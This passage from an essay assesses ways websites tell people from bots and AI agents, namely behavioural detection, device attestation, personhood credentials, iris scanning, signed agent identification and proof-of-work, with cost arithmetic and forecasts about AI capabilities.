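The earlier benchmark also didn't count people wrongly flagged as agents, so a system that flagged every visitor would have come first. Suppose a detector flags 72 percent of agents and 2 percent of people, on a page where one visitor in 100 is an agent. Of 10,000 visitors, it flags 72 agents and 198 people, so nearly three quarters of the flagged visitors are human. That proportion rises as agents become rarer, and according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), agents were still a tiny share of traffic in 2025, although their number had grown enormously.

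Roundtable also makes a forecast in an article summarised in its *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*. It argues that people and language models work under such different constraints that "scaling AI will only widen this gap". The argument has some merit, because an agent has no hand that tires or overshoots, and learning to solve harder problems would not give it one. Roundtable found that bots often type with unnatural regularity and click with perfect precision.

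But Roundtable acknowledges that it tested agents in their default configurations, so these are differences that appear when nobody has tried to remove them. The case for reCAPTCHA's scanned words had the same weakness, because it rested on the failures of ordinary OCR programs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) made the opposite forecast in *Personhood credentials*, though they also gave no date. They expected systems that look for unusual behaviour to catch agents at first, but thought that agents might eventually learn to imitate human behaviour convincingly.

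### Letting the device vouch for its user

Device attestation replaces guesses about behaviour with a statement from the company that made the visitor's phone or computer. Apple introduced one version, Private Access Tokens, in its 2022 operating systems. When a website requests a token, Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and a separate issuer signs a token that the device passes to the website. The token shows that the visit comes from a real device without identifying the device.

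The method depends on a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the issuer has a public key (n, e) and a private key d. The device chooses a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ, which reveals nothing about m. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power d:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n).

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the website later receives m with its signature, it can check the signature against the public key. Even if the website and the issuer compare records, they can't tell which request the token came from.

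A token shows that a device is genuine, but not that a person is using it. An attacker can buy phones and have software operate them. Attestation therefore relies on a forecast that this will be too expensive for attackers, which depends on how many tokens each phone can get. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and can get ten tokens an hour. Over a year, it would get 87,600 tokens at about $1.14 per 1,000, which is within the range that solving services charge for 1,000 reCAPTCHA answers. A limit of one token an hour would make each token ten times as expensive, but a person who opened several protected pages in an hour would run out of tokens.

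People with old or unusual devices can't get tokens, and device manufacturers gain some control over who can use the web. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) describes a newer proposal meant to avoid these problems, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. A site that has good reason to think a visitor is a person, or an agent working for one, would issue anonymous tokens that the visitor's browser could present to other sites.

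According to the proposal, PACT should not exclude particular devices or browsers. Its developers plan to submit it for standardisation, but in June 2026 they had not decided what would count as good evidence that a visitor is a person. If an issuing site relied on background scoring, for example, PACT would spread that site's mistakes to every site that accepted its tokens.

### Personhood credentials

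Adler and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and many other organisations, proposed a more direct solution called a personhood credential. This is a digital token showing that its holder is a real, distinct person without revealing who they are. They based it on their claim that AI could neither pass as a person in the physical world nor break the best cryptography.

To enrol, a person gives an issuer evidence, such as a passport, that required them to appear in person at some point. The issuer checks that they don't already have one of its credentials and then grants one. They keep it on a phone or computer and can use it on many websites without enrolling again.

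Adler and colleagues require an issuer to give each person at most one credential, with an expiry date or regular checks to limit theft and transfer. They also require that nobody be able to use the credential to link a person's activity across websites, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

These requirements seem to conflict, since a site has to recognise a credential it has seen before without being able to identify it. A standard way to reconcile them is to put a secret number k inside the credential. For a website named s, the holder's device computes a pseudonym

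P = F(k, s),

where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know k. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that P came from a validly signed credential and reveals nothing else. The same person always gets the same P on the same site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. On another site the pseudonym is different, and nobody can match the two without k. The issuer must not learn k either, or it could work out every holder's pseudonym everywhere.

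The strongest argument for such credentials is that they would still work if AI could do everything people can do online, because imitating a person perfectly wouldn't give an AI a credential. Adler and colleagues also warned that without the credentials, websites overwhelmed by bots might demand legal identification and link people's names to everything they did online.

The forecast is now that AI can't do two things. The first is to pass as a person in front of an official. That requires a body, so the assumption looks safe for now, though it covers only enrolment. The second is to solve certain mathematical problems for which Adler and colleagues knew of no efficient method. That assumption has looked less safe since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

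### Selling, lending and delegating

A credential shows only that a person once enrolled, so someone else may be using it now. Adler and colleagues expected "authentication farms" to appear if websites did not limit how often a credential could be used. In these farms, people would verify accounts and hand them to AI, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes it much more expensive to open accounts in bulk. A paid worker can solve thousands of puzzles and come back the next day, but has only one credential from each issuer. If a site accepts m issuers and allows a accounts per credential, one person can open at most m × a accounts, so an attacker needs at least N/(m × a) people to open N accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, 9,000 accounts require 3,000 people. If each of them wanted $20, the accounts would cost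 $60,000, compared with $9 to get past 9,000 CAPTCHAs at $1 per 1,000 answers.

The advantage shrinks as more websites accept the credentials. With 50 websites, the same $20 buys 150 accounts at about 13 cents each. That is still more than 100 times the price of a CAPTCHA answer, but the buyer gains more from each seller and can afford to offer more. A pilot with a few thousand users will therefore provide little evidence of how many people would sell their credentials once the scheme is popular.

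Holders can also let an AI agent act for them without selling their credentials. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who signs up to a dating site with a credential and then has an AI write the messages. The site would have to detect this from the account's behaviour, such as activity at all hours, which again assumes that programs behave differently from people. The credential still limits the damage, because one person can't run a hundred such profiles.

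Other sites would welcome delegation. An agent could present its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person, and a site could suspend that person if the agent misbehaved. But the credential doesn't reveal the owner's name, so someone the agent cheated still wouldn't know whom to sue.

The system can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and a site that required a credential based on one would exclude them. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Even without such abuse, people might speak less freely because they doubted that the system was anonymous. Anyone a site banned by mistake would find it much harder to return. Honest people who lost their phones would be locked out if credentials were hard to replace, but making replacement easy would let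 dishonest people collect several.

Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers to reduce the power of any one, so they accept that a person may hold more than one credential. British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential when they wrote, but a private company ran the largest scheme of this general kind.

### Scanning irises

That company is Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the company's project, World, enrols people with a metal sphere called the Orb. The Orb photographs a person's face and irises, checks that the person is human and hasn't enrolled before, and issues a World ID. Adler and colleagues thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity for help with their paper, but didn't endorse World ID or assess whether it met their two requirements.

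Irises appeal to designers because nearly everyone has them, including people without a passport, and because nobody can easily get a second pair. But a check for uniqueness has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so it becomes more demanding as the system grows. If two different people's irises match by mistake with probability f, and N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

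1 − (1 − f)^N.

To keep this below 1 percent with 18 million people enrolled, f must be below about one in 1.8 billion. With a billion people enrolled, it must be below one in 100 billion. Loosening the check for duplicates would let more people enrol twice.

Gizmodo reported that World had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, toward a goal of a billion. Adler and colleagues report 6 million sign-ups for July 2024. If the two figures are comparable, the total tripled in 21 months, and at that rate it would reach a billion in late 2032. If World instead kept adding the same number of people each month, reaching a billion would take more than 140 years. Tools for Humanity announced layoffs in June. World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but proving one is human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for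 Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

The company has been looking for uses beyond its cryptocurrency. In July it raised $52 million to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. In October, Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, covered its tools for banks, which combine credentials with liveness checks meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. No bank had publicly signed up by then. The first partners for the Zoom product included Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, but Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

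On Zoom, the system compares the face the Orb photographed, a live selfie taken in the World app, and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears next to the participant. To argue for the feature, World cites an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

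The Zoom check again depends on a forecast about AI, which the Orb was supposed to make unnecessary. An Orb enrols people face to face, but the company receives selfies and video calls as images, and a good deepfake of an executive is designed to match the executive's face. Security then depends on the attacker not having the executive's phone and on the app recognising a synthetic selfie. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could increasingly imitate someone turning their head on camera when asked, which had once been reasonable evidence of a live person. They urged standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence they placed in remote face checks.

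The badge lasts for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. It therefore shows that the right person was present at the last check, but it is weaker evidence of who is on the call now.

Regulators have objected more to how World obtained consent than to the accuracy of its scans. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there because World had induced people to enrol with cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy commission ordered the project to stop for a similar reason, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, replies that users don't have to give the company their photographs, and points to its open-source code. World stores the signed copy of the Orb's image on the user's phone. This answers part of the privacy objection, but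 not the question of whether someone who needs the money is free to refuse.

Critics can also argue that Altman has a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's video generator makes convincing fakes easier to produce while his other company, World, sells protection against them. The conflict is real, but it doesn't show that the protection fails.

### Identifying the agents

All of these methods try to establish that a person is present, but websites increasingly want to admit some programs too. Automated requests overtook human ones on Cloudflare's network in 2026, and Rijo puts their share of requests for web pages at 57.4 percent in the week to 5 June. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had expected the crossover about a year and a half later, near the end of 2027. He had forecast a measurable outcome with a date, and he too underestimated the pace of change, but his forecast was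 about how much people would use bots, not what bots can do.

Castle, a fraud detection company, divides AI traffic into crawlers that collect training text, search bots that fetch current information to answer a user's question, and agents that log in or buy things for someone. A shop may want business from agents but not visits from crawlers, in which case whether a visitor is human is the wrong question. Turnstile's failure to flag any agent in October may therefore matter less to a shop than to a site that collects votes.

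With signed identification, an agent can show who operates it in a way that others can't fake. Under a protocol called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The website checks the signature to confirm which company operates the agent. The website's owner still has to decide whether to trust that company, and the signature doesn't show who is giving the agent its instructions.

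This method assumes only one limit on AI's abilities, that it can't forge signatures. Its weakness is that a malicious bot won't sign. Adler and colleagues, discussing agents backed by personhood credentials, point to a result from economics that could help. If trustworthy parties can prove that they are trustworthy, they have reason to do so, and a party that offers no proof then looks less trustworthy.

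A missing signature is stronger evidence that an agent is malicious when more honest agents sign. DataDome (2026), which sells bot protection, found that 80 percent of AI agents did not identify themselves properly. Suppose that five agents in 100 are malicious and none of those sign. If 20 of the 95 honest agents sign, malicious agents make up 6 percent of the unsigned ones, barely above their 5 percent share of all agents. If 90 percent of the honest agents sign, the share rises to about 34 percent. A site could then reasonably turn unsigned agents away, whereas at the lower signing rate nearly all the agents it turned away would be honest. It would still have to recognise agents that pretend to be people.

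### The case for keeping puzzles

hCaptcha argued in February 2026 that puzzles remain worthwhile because they raise attackers' costs. It reported that its customers regularly saw the total volume of attacks fall by 70 to 90 percent. It also said that AI models still differ from people on simple tasks that take a few seconds, and that these differences would be "very difficult to eradicate" and useful "for years to come". Like the forecast that pessimal print would hold "for many years", this one gives no date, and it comes from a company that sells the test.

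The economic argument is stronger than the forecast and doesn't depend on it, since even a test that programs can pass deters attackers if passing it would cost them more than they would earn. Most attacks may come from cruder programs, which may be why hCaptcha can report a large fall in attacks while missing nearly all the agents in Roundtable's comparison. An attacker whose slow, expensive agent can solve the puzzle still has to pay for the time it takes, as the expired challenge that Schneier highlighted shows.

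However, the number of attacks can fall much more than the harm they do. Suppose a site faces 100 attacks, of which 80 would earn the attacker a hundredth of a cent each and 20 would earn ten cents each. A puzzle that costs a tenth of a cent to pass stops the 80. The number of attacks falls by 80 percent, but the attackers' total earnings before costs fall by less than half a percent.

Some sites now require visitors' computers to do some work, instead of setting a task that people do better than machines. Anubis, a free program released in January 2025 and adopted by the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg, makes each visitor's browser do a calculation before the page loads. The browser has to find an input whose hash begins with a set number of zeros. The only known way is to try inputs until one works. Each additional zero in binary doubles the average number of tries, so k zeros take about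 2ᵏ tries. Bots can pass as easily as people, but a bot that loads a million pages has to do the work a million times.

Anubis requires a forecast of the price of computing and of what a page is worth to a bot, but not of AI capabilities. If the calculation takes one second on a processor that rents for four cents an hour, 1,000 pages cost the attacker about 1.1 cents. That may be enough to discourage a crawler that collects pages worth almost nothing. The cheapest CAPTCHA answers from 2Captcha cost 50 cents per 1,000. To make 1,000 pages cost that much, the site would have to make every visitor with a similar processor wait about 45 seconds, and people with older phones would wait longer.
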